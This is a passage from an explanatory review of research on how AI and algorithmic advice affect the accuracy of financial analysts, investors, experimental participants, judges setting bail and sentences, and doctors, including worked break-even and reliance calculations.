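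Analysts also chose their own data supplier. The share of reports citing FactSet roughly doubled, from about 25% before the launch to nearly 50% by late 2024, and it grew most among smaller brokerages and larger teams. If analysts turned to FactSet for the forecasts they found hardest, FactSet would look harmful even if it wasn't. Comparing forecasts for the same company in the same year reduces this problem but can't remove it. The researchers ran the same test on reports that cited FactSet's competitors and found no similar fall, so an industry-wide change is unlikely to be the cause.

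JPMorgan and Wells Fargo wrote about 60% of the reports, so the findings describe their analysts more than the profession as a whole. Investors also want more from a report than an earnings forecast, and a client who wanted to understand an industry may have welcomed the extra topics.

The tools studied are also old now. FactSet combined Mercury with its other AI products in November 2024, just after the study's data end, and Bloomberg launched a conversational assistant for its terminal in February 2026. A newer system might reconcile the evidence as well as collect it, but we can't tell from the study whether that would help.

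Analysts didn't expect much improvement in accuracy. Xue and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Christ, Kim and Yip, who found that 58% of professional analysts were reluctant to use generative AI in their research. Only 9% said that it improved forecast accuracy, while 55% were concerned about accuracy or bias. These opinions are consistent with the results from scored forecasts, though they are weaker evidence.

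### Studies in which AI helped

Italy banned ChatGPT for a month in 2023, which let researchers study what happened when analysts lost access to an AI tool. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies and could still use ChatGPT. During the ban, the analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer forecasts than the foreign analysts. Xue and colleagues count this study among those that found AI makes forecasts more accurate.

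An earlier version of the work, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also examined the Italian stock market. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell a share widened during the ban. A wider gap makes trading more expensive and often means that some investors fear others know more than they do. The gap widened most for companies that few analysts followed, which suggests that AI had been most useful where there was little other analysis.

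Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions, also seem to have gained. In *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), Sheng, Sun and colleagues studied 644 hedge fund companies from 2016 to 2024. After ChatGPT's arrival, funds that relied on it more heavily earned 2% to 4% a year more than those that relied on it less, after adjusting for the risks they took. (This compares a fund a quarter of the way from the top of the ranking with one a quarter of the way from the bottom.)

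The funds didn't disclose how they used ChatGPT, so the researchers had to infer it from the funds' trades. They gave ChatGPT the transcripts of companies' calls with investors and asked 14 questions about each, such as whether the company expected its revenue to rise. They tested how much better they could explain a fund's trades by adding ChatGPT's answers to ordinary financial data. They assumed that the bigger the improvement, the more the fund relied on ChatGPT.

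A fund could reach the same conclusions as ChatGPT without using it, and if it made money from them, the study would wrongly attribute the profit to ChatGPT. Sheng and colleagues estimate that their test misclassifies only about 2% of funds, because it identified very few users before 2021. But the test also implies that 21% of hedge funds had adopted the technology in 2022, although ChatGPT was not released to the public until 30 November that year. Programmers could use the underlying model from March, so 21% is possible, but it seems high.

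The researchers also surveyed fund managers, and the answers broadly matched what they had inferred from the trades. Goyal (2025), who discussed the paper at a conference, said the biggest challenge was measuring how much the funds relied on ChatGPT, but thought the researchers' solution was clever and reasonable.

Even by the researchers' own figures, small, young and less active hedge funds had no significant gains, and neither did investment companies that weren't hedge funds. Funds that had hired people with AI skills before ChatGPT's release gained much more than those that hadn't. ChatGPT was available to all of them, so access alone evidently wasn't enough to produce gains.

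The gains may not last either. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu studied hedge funds that had used AI since the early 2010s, mostly long before ChatGPT. These funds did better than other hedge funds at first, but their advantage shrank, even among the first to adopt AI. Investors profit by knowing something that other investors don't, so we would expect the advantage to shrink as more of them use the same tool. An analyst's forecasts, by contrast, don't get worse when other analysts' forecasts improve, although her ranking does.

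### When AI articles arrived and then disappeared

Seeking Alpha is a website where investors, many of them amateurs, publish articles about stocks. After ChatGPT's launch, the proportion of articles that AI detectors flagged rose from about 1.6% to a peak of 13.5%. In 2023 the site banned AI-written articles, and the proportion fell steeply. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises a study of about 76,000 articles from this period by Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou (2026).

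Authors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't, and this reversed after the ban. Readers seemed to value AI-assisted articles less. Trading in a company's shares rose by 15.6% between the ten minutes before a human-written article was published and the ten minutes after, but by only 8.0% for an AI-assisted one. AI-assisted articles also got fewer comments, and the site's editors recommended them less often. Articles by authors with at least 18 months' experience on the site did better than those by people who joined just after ChatGPT's launch.

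A small reaction doesn't prove that an article was wrong. Readers may have recognised the style and stopped reading, or the article may have repeated things they already knew. AI detectors also make mistakes, so some articles were probably in the wrong group.

Despite this, the market as a whole seems to have benefited. The share of companies with at least some coverage on the site rose from about 40% to 47% at the peak of AI use, and many of the newly covered companies were small ones that nobody had been writing about. Stocks became 5% to 6% easier to trade, and prices reflected news faster. So a worse-than-average article could still be useful if the company would otherwise have had no coverage.

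Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that AI content helped prices reflect information on Seeking Alpha, where editors review articles, but encouraged uninformed trading on WallStreetBets, a largely unmoderated Reddit forum. People on WallStreetBets used AI most when amateur investors were already buying heavily. The researchers attribute the difference between the sites to users' motives and how each site was run.

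### What could explain the different results?

Xue and colleagues' explanation is that the tools did different jobs. Analysts in Italy had used ChatGPT mainly to save time on routine work such as summarising documents, so the ban left them with less attention for other work. Mercury gave analysts more data, charts and comparisons to consider, which took up their attention. This is Simon's old rule that a computer helps with overload only if it absorbs more information than it produces.

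The hedge fund results fit this explanation fairly well. Most of the funds that adopted AI used it to process financial text, and a system that turns an hour-long call into a few answers leaves less to read. But a fund with specialist staff can also check those answers better and build them into its trading more easily, so its staff may have mattered more than the tool.

Differences in workload could partly explain why the results differ, even if the tools were identical. In the FactSet study, the harm came from analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or had several forecasts to revise at once. A study that mostly observed people with time to spare might find no harm. However, analysts in the FactSet study who had more time didn't clearly improve either, so workload can't explain why AI helped in another study.

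The studies also measured different things. Issuing more forecasts, earning higher returns and making shares easier to trade are benefits, but none of them means that individual forecasts became more accurate. AI could have let Italian analysts publish more forecasts while making busy American analysts' forecasts slightly less accurate.

Whether cheap analysis makes decisions worse probably depends most on how much analysis people already had. In the coffee-machine example, the first report added 22 to the value of the decision and the second added only 1.6. Seeking Alpha's writers were often publishing the first article about a neglected company, whereas the American analysts were adding a quarter more material to reports that already cited about 19 sources. Cheap analysis may well have helped on Seeking Alpha and done little or no good in the American analysts' reports.

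None of these studies assigned the tools at random, so these explanations are still plausible guesses. A large brokerage could test them by giving some analysts a system that finds more evidence, others a system that only condenses what they already have, and the rest no new tool. It could then score all their forecasts when the companies report their earnings.

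## How does AI advice change what a person concludes?

Experimenters can assign AI tools at random, unlike the researchers who studied analysts and investors. They can also set questions with known answers, so they can tell when the advice is wrong. But these experiments are less realistic. Many participants were solving puzzles or sorting pictures, and most of the AI systems they used are now old.

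### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before researchers began testing chatbots. It included only experiments that tested people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

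To put different tasks on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

*g* = (average score of people with AI − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

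The reported gain over people alone may be somewhat too large, because the researchers found signs that studies showing such a gain were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

### How a team can beat the person and lose to the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments that had the same design and an equally accurate AI, but opposite results.

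| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Suppose people side with the AI in a share *q* of their disagreements with it, and pick those occasions at random. Their accuracy would then be:

person's accuracy + *q* × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with AI advice, while the AI scored 73%. If *q* is the share of disagreements in which people followed the AI, then 55 + *q* × 18 = 69, so *q* is about 78%. People who chose at random which 78% of disagreements to follow the AI in would get this result. They would score higher than they did alone because they usually followed the AI, which was more accurate than they were, but lower than the AI because they sometimes overruled it.

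Random choices can't explain the bird result, because no value of *q* gives more than 81%. People must have been fairly good at telling when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. Their pooled results fit this idea. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

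The better of AI alone and people alone is a demanding baseline, because someone has to know in advance which one that is. Averaged over these two tasks, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 68%, and people with AI 79.5%. A firm that didn't know which kind of task it faced would have done best by having people work with AI. This result depends on the size of the gain on the bird task, though, and two tasks are too few to support a general rule.

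### Choosing and creating

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared tasks in which people chose from fixed options with tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image. People working with AI scored −0.27 on choosing and +0.19 on creating, relative to the better of the person and the AI alone. The gain on creating comes from only 34 results and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

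They think this is because creative work includes routine parts that a person can hand over while keeping the parts that need insight. In most of the experiments on choosing, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the task between them beforehand. Their average result was positive but could easily be due to chance.

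Writing a pricing study is a creating task, while deciding whether to launch a coffee machine is a choosing task. The manager could therefore gain a lot from AI when she writes and still use its advice badly when she decides. But the comparison with the AI alone makes sense only if the AI could make the whole decision. The launch decision requires judging how bad it would be to lose the bank's credit, and classifying birds involves no judgment of that kind.

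Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review of generative AI drew on almost entirely different studies from their 2024 review. It found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, though the gap shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 when the team dropped the outlying experiments. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. People also gained more when the AI explained its answer, whereas the 2024 review had found no clear benefit from explanations.

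The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways too. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026.

### Answers made wrong on purpose

AI systems often make mistakes on hard questions that people would also get wrong, which makes the effect of bad advice difficult to measure. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this problem by deciding at random when the AI would be wrong. In their three preregistered experiments, 1,372 participants made a total of 9,593 attempts at puzzles.

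Each puzzle had a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind and a right answer that takes some thought. Suppose a kettle and a mug cost £22 together and the kettle costs £20 more than the mug. The mug costs £1, but the tempting answer is £2. Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

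In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Shaw and Nave report a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. If they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

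The 80% figure probably overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were tempting ones that people often give anyway, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Of every 100 people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, at most 20 gave the right answer. If they would otherwise have done as well as people without AI, about 46 would have been right, so the bad advice misled about 26 of them. Most of the others who followed it would have been wrong anyway.

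It's also hard to tell from someone's answer how much thinking they did. A person could work through the chatbot's explanation, find it convincing and still be wrong. Participants also didn't know that the chatbot was rigged, so trusting it was reasonable if ChatGPT had usually been right when they used it before. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender isn't always irrational. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the research from their business school, adds that deferring may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate.

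The chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. But because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, they solved only about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46%. Confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. The older experiments with case histories and football facts found a similar pattern, in which extra material raised confidence much more than accuracy.

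### Deadlines, bonuses and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without AI, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 47% for people with no time limit. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice were right 71% of the time when the chatbot was right, but only 12% of the time when it was wrong. These people had chosen to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, the results suggest that a report could greatly help or hurt a manager with an hour until her deadline, depending on its quality.

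A deadline mostly lowered accuracy across the board, partly because Shaw and Nave counted unfinished puzzles as wrong. It didn't clearly make people less selective about which advice they followed.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 online participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without bonuses or feedback. They were also slightly more likely to accept its right answers, so they weren't just more suspicious of everything it said.

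Shaw and Nave combined the bonuses and the feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped. This matters because a firm can pay people for good decisions but can rarely tell a manager within seconds whether her launch was a mistake.

### How often does the AI have to be right?

The first experiment gives a rough break-even point. If the AI is right with probability *p*, people gain 25 points on average when it's right and lose 15 when it's wrong. They come out ahead if:

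25*p* > 15(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.375

On these averages, AI advice improves people's accuracy if the AI is right more than 37.5% of the time. The threshold is this low because the puzzles are designed to trick people. People usually got them wrong without help, so there were more wrong answers for the AI to correct than right answers for it to spoil.

The break-even point would be higher for anyone who is good at the task. Someone who always follows the AI will be right exactly as often as it is, so if she is right 90% of the time alone, the AI has to be right more than 90% of the time to improve her accuracy. The third experiment provides tentative evidence for this.

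| Experiment | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | AI breaks even when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% of the time |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% of the time |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% of the time |

(The first row gives 36% rather than 37.5% because it uses the unrounded figures.)

Bonuses and feedback made people better at using the AI, but they helped people working without it even more, so careful people had less to gain from right advice and more to lose from wrong advice. The last break-even figure is very rough, because each participant in that experiment attempted only one puzzle without AI. The uncertainty in that baseline alone means the true break-even point could be anywhere from about a third to about 70%.

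The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that a mistake caused by wrong advice costs *k* times as much as right advice saves. The break-even point becomes:

*p* = 15*k* / (25 + 15*k*)

If *k* is 10, the AI has to be right roughly 86% of the time, and if *k* is 100, roughly 98%. Both figures assume that the AI's errors are spread evenly. A forecasting system might be right about forty ordinary products and wrong about the one that bankrupts the firm, and its average accuracy would still look excellent. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail, where rare errors can be extremely harmful. A person who lowers the average score may still be worth keeping involved if she catches enough of those errors.

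The 15-point loss would probably also change with the AI's error rate. In the experiment, the chatbot was wrong half the time, and people who received feedback could learn to doubt it. If an AI is wrong one time in fifty, people have much less reason to check its answers, so each wrong answer might be more likely to mislead someone who would otherwise have been right.

### Executives and the Nvidia share price

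An experiment in *Harvard Business Review* used a task closer to executive work than puzzles with a known solution. More than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia one month ahead. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), they first saw a chart of the recent price and each made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them to consult ChatGPT or to discuss the question with other participants, and they forecast again.

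People who used ChatGPT when forecasting next month's share price became more optimistic and more overconfident than those who talked to colleagues, and their forecasts were less accurate. Those who talked to colleagues lowered their forecasts by about $2.20 on average, according to Çelebi. The researchers treated very precise forecasts as a sign of overconfidence, since nobody can know next month's share price to the cent.

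Nvidia's shares had already risen a great deal. An AI model trained on what people write about shares may have learned to predict that a rise will continue, while a colleague is more likely to say that it can't last. This is a guess, but it would explain the direction of the difference.

The result on accuracy is weaker than the result on optimism. Everyone forecast Nvidia's share price, so their errors depended heavily on how that one stock happened to perform. If Nvidia had had a better month, the optimists might have been more accurate. But the first private forecasts show whether people raised or lowered their forecasts after getting advice, regardless of the later price.

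The experiment compared using ChatGPT with talking to colleagues, so some of the difference could come from those discussions improving forecasts rather than ChatGPT making them worse. Both groups saw the same chart, and neither had many reports to read. The executives used a version of ChatGPT from mid-2025 or earlier. A later system might look up current analysis and give a range instead of a single number, but an executive could still use the optimistic end as her forecast.

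### Rejecting good advice

People can also make worse decisions by ignoring a machine that is better than they are. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

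In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people numerical advice and varied whether they said it came from an algorithm or from other people. Members of the public moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

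The two findings are compatible, because people in the 2015 experiments became averse to the model after watching it fail, while people in the 2019 experiments mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Shaw and Nave draw a similar contrast, citing the first paper for how people respond after seeing an algorithm err and the second for their preferences in structured tasks. Expertise also seems to matter, since people who trust their own forecasts rely less on anyone else's.

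Dropping a tool after one mistake can be reasonable. Suppose a manager thinks a new forecasting tool is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). If its first forecast is wrong, the chance that it's good falls from 50% to 20%. But if it gets nine forecasts right and one wrong, that chance is about 91%, and she should keep it. Even a good tool has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten forecasts, so a manager who drops tools after one mistake will often drop good ones. The people in the 2015 experiments had less reason to drop the model than a manager with a new tool would, because some of them had seen it do better than the person they bet on.

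In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who saw the chatbot's errors became more willing to accept its right answers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding on aversion, because the rates cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, so anyone who gave up on it dropped out of the count. People could also check a puzzle's answer by working it out, but they can't check a forecast until the result arrives. It seems plausible that people become selective when they can check advice as they go, and reject the whole tool when they can't. Testing this would require giving people the same tool, with the same record of errors, on both kinds of task.

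### How researchers measure reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* why asking people how much they trust a system, though the simplest approach, isn't enough. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do. Someone can distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or trust it highly without having tested its advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, so a firm that tries to raise its staff's trust in AI could easily make their decisions worse.

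Researchers can instead count how often people agree with the AI, but this can mislead too, because two parties can agree by coincidence or be wrong together. A better method is to record the person's own answer, show the advice, and then record the final answer. Researchers can then look separately at the cases where only the AI was right and those where only the person was right:

share of good advice accepted = cases where she switches to the AI's right answer / cases where only the AI was right

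share of bad advice resisted = cases where she keeps her own right answer / cases where only she was right

Suppose a manager makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI adviser. Their initial answers are both right on 40 decisions and both wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 30, and only she is right on 20. Alone, she would be right 60% of the time and the AI 70%.

| How she uses the advice | Sides with the AI in disagreements | Good advice accepted | Bad advice resisted | Final accuracy |
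|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Always follows it | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Usually follows it | 72% | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| Picks her occasions well | 40% | 60% | 90% | 76% |

She does best in the last row, although she sides with the AI in less than half of their disagreements. Someone who measured only agreement would conclude that she underused the AI. Calculating either share still requires knowing afterwards who was right, which is the flaw Guo and colleagues pointed out.

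Asking people for their own answer first also changes the situation. A manager who has just committed herself to waiting may defend that choice, or may have thought harder than she otherwise would. In ordinary work, she would probably read the AI's report before forming a view. Shaw and Nave avoided this problem by comparing separate groups of people or separate puzzles, so they can't say what any one person would have answered alone. The executives did make a forecast first, which may have made them less open to advice than they would be in their ordinary work.

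Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and found only 22 that met their criteria. Twenty of the studies had two or more steps, like the method above, and twenty used novices. In seven, the researchers simulated the AI. Researchers don't agree on what counts as appropriate reliance, so two studies that both report improved reliance may have measured different things.

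### What better models would change

People would gain more on average from a more accurate model. Based on Shaw and Nave's figures, an AI that is right half the time would add 5 percentage points to people's accuracy, and one that is right 95% of the time would add 23. GPT-4o gave wrong answers in their experiment because the researchers had told it to, so the results don't show how often a current model would mislead people.

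The shortfall against the AI alone could well grow, though. In the 2024 review, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone mainly on tasks where the AI was better than the person, and there will be more such tasks as models improve. Both findings could then become stronger, with people gaining more from AI while their overrides do more harm. It would help if models reliably marked uncertain answers, because people would know which ones to check. But people would also have to act on the warning, and they won't learn to do that just from getting more accurate answers.

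Better models also do not make it easier to learn from mistakes. Shaw and Nave's participants improved when they had frequent errors to learn from and immediate feedback on each one. If an AI system were wrong about one launch in a hundred, a manager who decided on four launches a year would wait 25 years, on average, to see it fail.

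## What do judges, doctors and business owners do with advice from a machine?

Judges in many American courts were getting predictions from algorithms long before chatbots existed. They decide real cases and see predictions from the same tool week after week. But it is harder to tell whether advice helped a judge than whether it helped someone solve a puzzle, because nobody can see what would have happened if the judge had decided the other way.

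### A risk score at a bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail first. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment predicts how likely the person is to miss a court date, commit a crime or commit a violent crime if released. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risks of a missed date and a new crime on six levels, and adds a yes-or-no warning about violence. A fixed formula combines these results with local policy, such as how much risk the county will accept, to recommend release on a signed promise or cash bail.

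Researchers ran a randomised trial in which the judge saw the assessment at some hearings but not others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. The formula produced a recommendation in every case, so the researchers could also compare the judge's decisions with recommendations the judge hadn't seen.

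| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Was more lenient than it | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Was harsher than it | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation more often after seeing it, but still departed from it in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation seems to have changed who had to post bail more than how many people did. When the recommendation was bail, the judge imposed it in 52% of cases after seeing the recommendation and 43% without it. When the recommendation was release, the judge imposed bail in 11% of cases after seeing it and 15% without it.

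The judge's decisions didn't become measurably more accurate. An earlier analysis by Imai's team, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found only suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap.

### The outcome nobody sees

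To count the judge's errors, the researchers had to deal with a gap in the records. A mistake is visible if the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not if the judge demands bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A change in the judge's choices, like the one in the table, therefore can't show whether the choices got better.

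Random assignment solves much of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge handles 500 hearings without the score and releases 315 people who behave and 60 who don't. In another 500 hearings with the score, the judge releases 325 who behave and 50 who don't. Chance decided which hearings got the score, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. Nobody knows that number. But if 10 more of them went free with the score, then 10 fewer had to post bail unnecessarily. There were also 10 fewer harmful releases, so the score prevented 20 errors. In general:

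change in errors = (change in released people who offend) − (change in released people who behave)

In the real trial, this change was too small to distinguish from zero.

The method gives a less exact estimate of how the algorithm would do alone. If the algorithm would have released someone but the judge demanded bail, nobody knows how that person would have behaved without it. The researchers could therefore only calculate the best and worst cases for the algorithm. Even in the best case, the algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. For violent crime, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. The researchers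 tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and none clearly favoured the algorithm.

They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older language model from Meta, and asked it to choose. It was harsher than the judge too, and less accurate.

These results come from one judge in one county and cover about 40% of the trial's cases. The calculation also measures decisions against how people behave after release without bail, so it ignores any effect of bail itself on their behaviour.

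### Why judges overrule the score

Kentucky made a risk assessment mandatory in 2011 and told judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without a cash bond unless they had a reason not to. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always complied. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants without a cash bond, while others released almost none.

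Judges in Kentucky were usually harsher than the algorithm, while the judge in Dane County was usually more lenient. These results don't show that judges generally use their discretion to soften a machine's advice or to toughen it.

From 2002, Virginia used a different score at sentencing to recommend probation or a shorter sentence, instead of the usual jail or prison term, for the lowest-risk quarter of eligible nonviolent offenders. The median judge followed the recommendation in only about 40% of these cases, but it still affected sentences. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff with those who scored just above it. The two groups were nearly alike, except that only those below the cutoff got the lenient recommendation. Offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely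 to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

The score therefore moved jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones, while the total stayed about the same. If it had helped judges identify the most dangerous people, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for the score with those who weren't, before and after Virginia introduced it, and found no robust evidence of a fall. This comparison doesn't require judging whether each sentence was right, but it could miss a small benefit because many other things affect crime.

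Much of the explanation is that the judges had another aim. Young people reoffend more, so the score rated them as riskier, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. With the score in use, the chance of jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, and Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the score. A judge who overrules the score because a 19-year-old seems less to blame isn't making a prediction error, and may even be making the better decision given the judge's own aims. In the published version of the research, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the score, fewer people would have been in jail or prison but the young would have received longer sentences.

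Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm that decided who stays in jail before trial cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. If some of the apparent errors in such studies come from judges pursuing other aims, the gains from better prediction will be smaller. Reoffending is also hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's own predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in it.

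Judges also have to think about blame. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but hardly notice when a judge jails someone harmless. A lenient score gives the judge some protection from blame. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only lengthen the recommended sentences, yet sentences for rape fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest one possible explanation, that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a lenient recommendation itself increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks this is because the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. These judges' motive would be much like that of the manager who ordered a second report to protect herself.

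### Were the judges right to overrule it?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The data are from one American city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

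This seems to contradict the trial in Dane County, where the judge did better than the algorithm. But that trial had only one judge, who might have been one of the good ones. The two studies also measure different things. Angelova and colleagues look at misconduct among the people judges released, while many of the algorithm's mistakes in Dane County were recommendations of unnecessary bail. An algorithm can be good at picking whom to release and still come with a formula that recommends bail too often.

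Average results may therefore hide the difference between a few people with good judgement and many without it. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in research on how different judges respond to advice.

### Radiologists who gained little from good advice

Doctors' accuracy is sometimes easier to measure, because a panel of specialists can agree on what an X-ray shows. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's predictions didn't, even though the AI was more accurate than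 most of them.

The average included both gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave high-confidence predictions and worse when its predictions were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the problem to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment.

One mistake was giving the AI's evidence too little weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of a disease being present are even, and a radiologist's own reading lowers them to 1 to 2. The AI provides separate evidence that should multiply the odds by 10, to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. If she gives that evidence only half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by the square root of 10 (about 3.2) instead and ends up at about 61%.

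They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. But a radiologist and the AI may both have noticed the same shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both. This is a strong conclusion from an experiment that used one AI system, which is now old, and did not affect any patient's treatment. But the mistakes don't depend on the system being bad, and giving too little weight to a more accurate AI's evidence would do more harm.

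### Physicians who improved on poor advice

In a more recent experiment, physicians did surprisingly well with advice that was often wrong. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied 228 American critical care physicians between October and December 2025. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and physicians have to choose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI searched hospital records for the 100 most similar moments in other patients' care, then ranked 12 combinations of fluid and drugs by how many of those patients died after each one.

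In the records of 6,928 patients it hadn't learned from, this AI's recommendations were associated with better results on average than the treating clinicians' choices. It did much worse in some kinds of complicated cases, such as those with many abnormal test results. Here too, nobody knows how a patient would have fared on a different treatment. If doctors gave a drug mostly to people who looked sicker in ways the records missed, the drug would look deadlier than it was.

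The researchers chose six complicated cases based on real patients. Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and the top-rated treatments counted as optimal. The researchers used these ratings in place of the missing outcomes, although experts can be wrong about what would have saved a patient.

Each physician got one of three kinds of advice and made one decision without any. To simulate what would have happened if physicians had always followed the AI, the researchers sampled from the unaided decisions that matched its advice.

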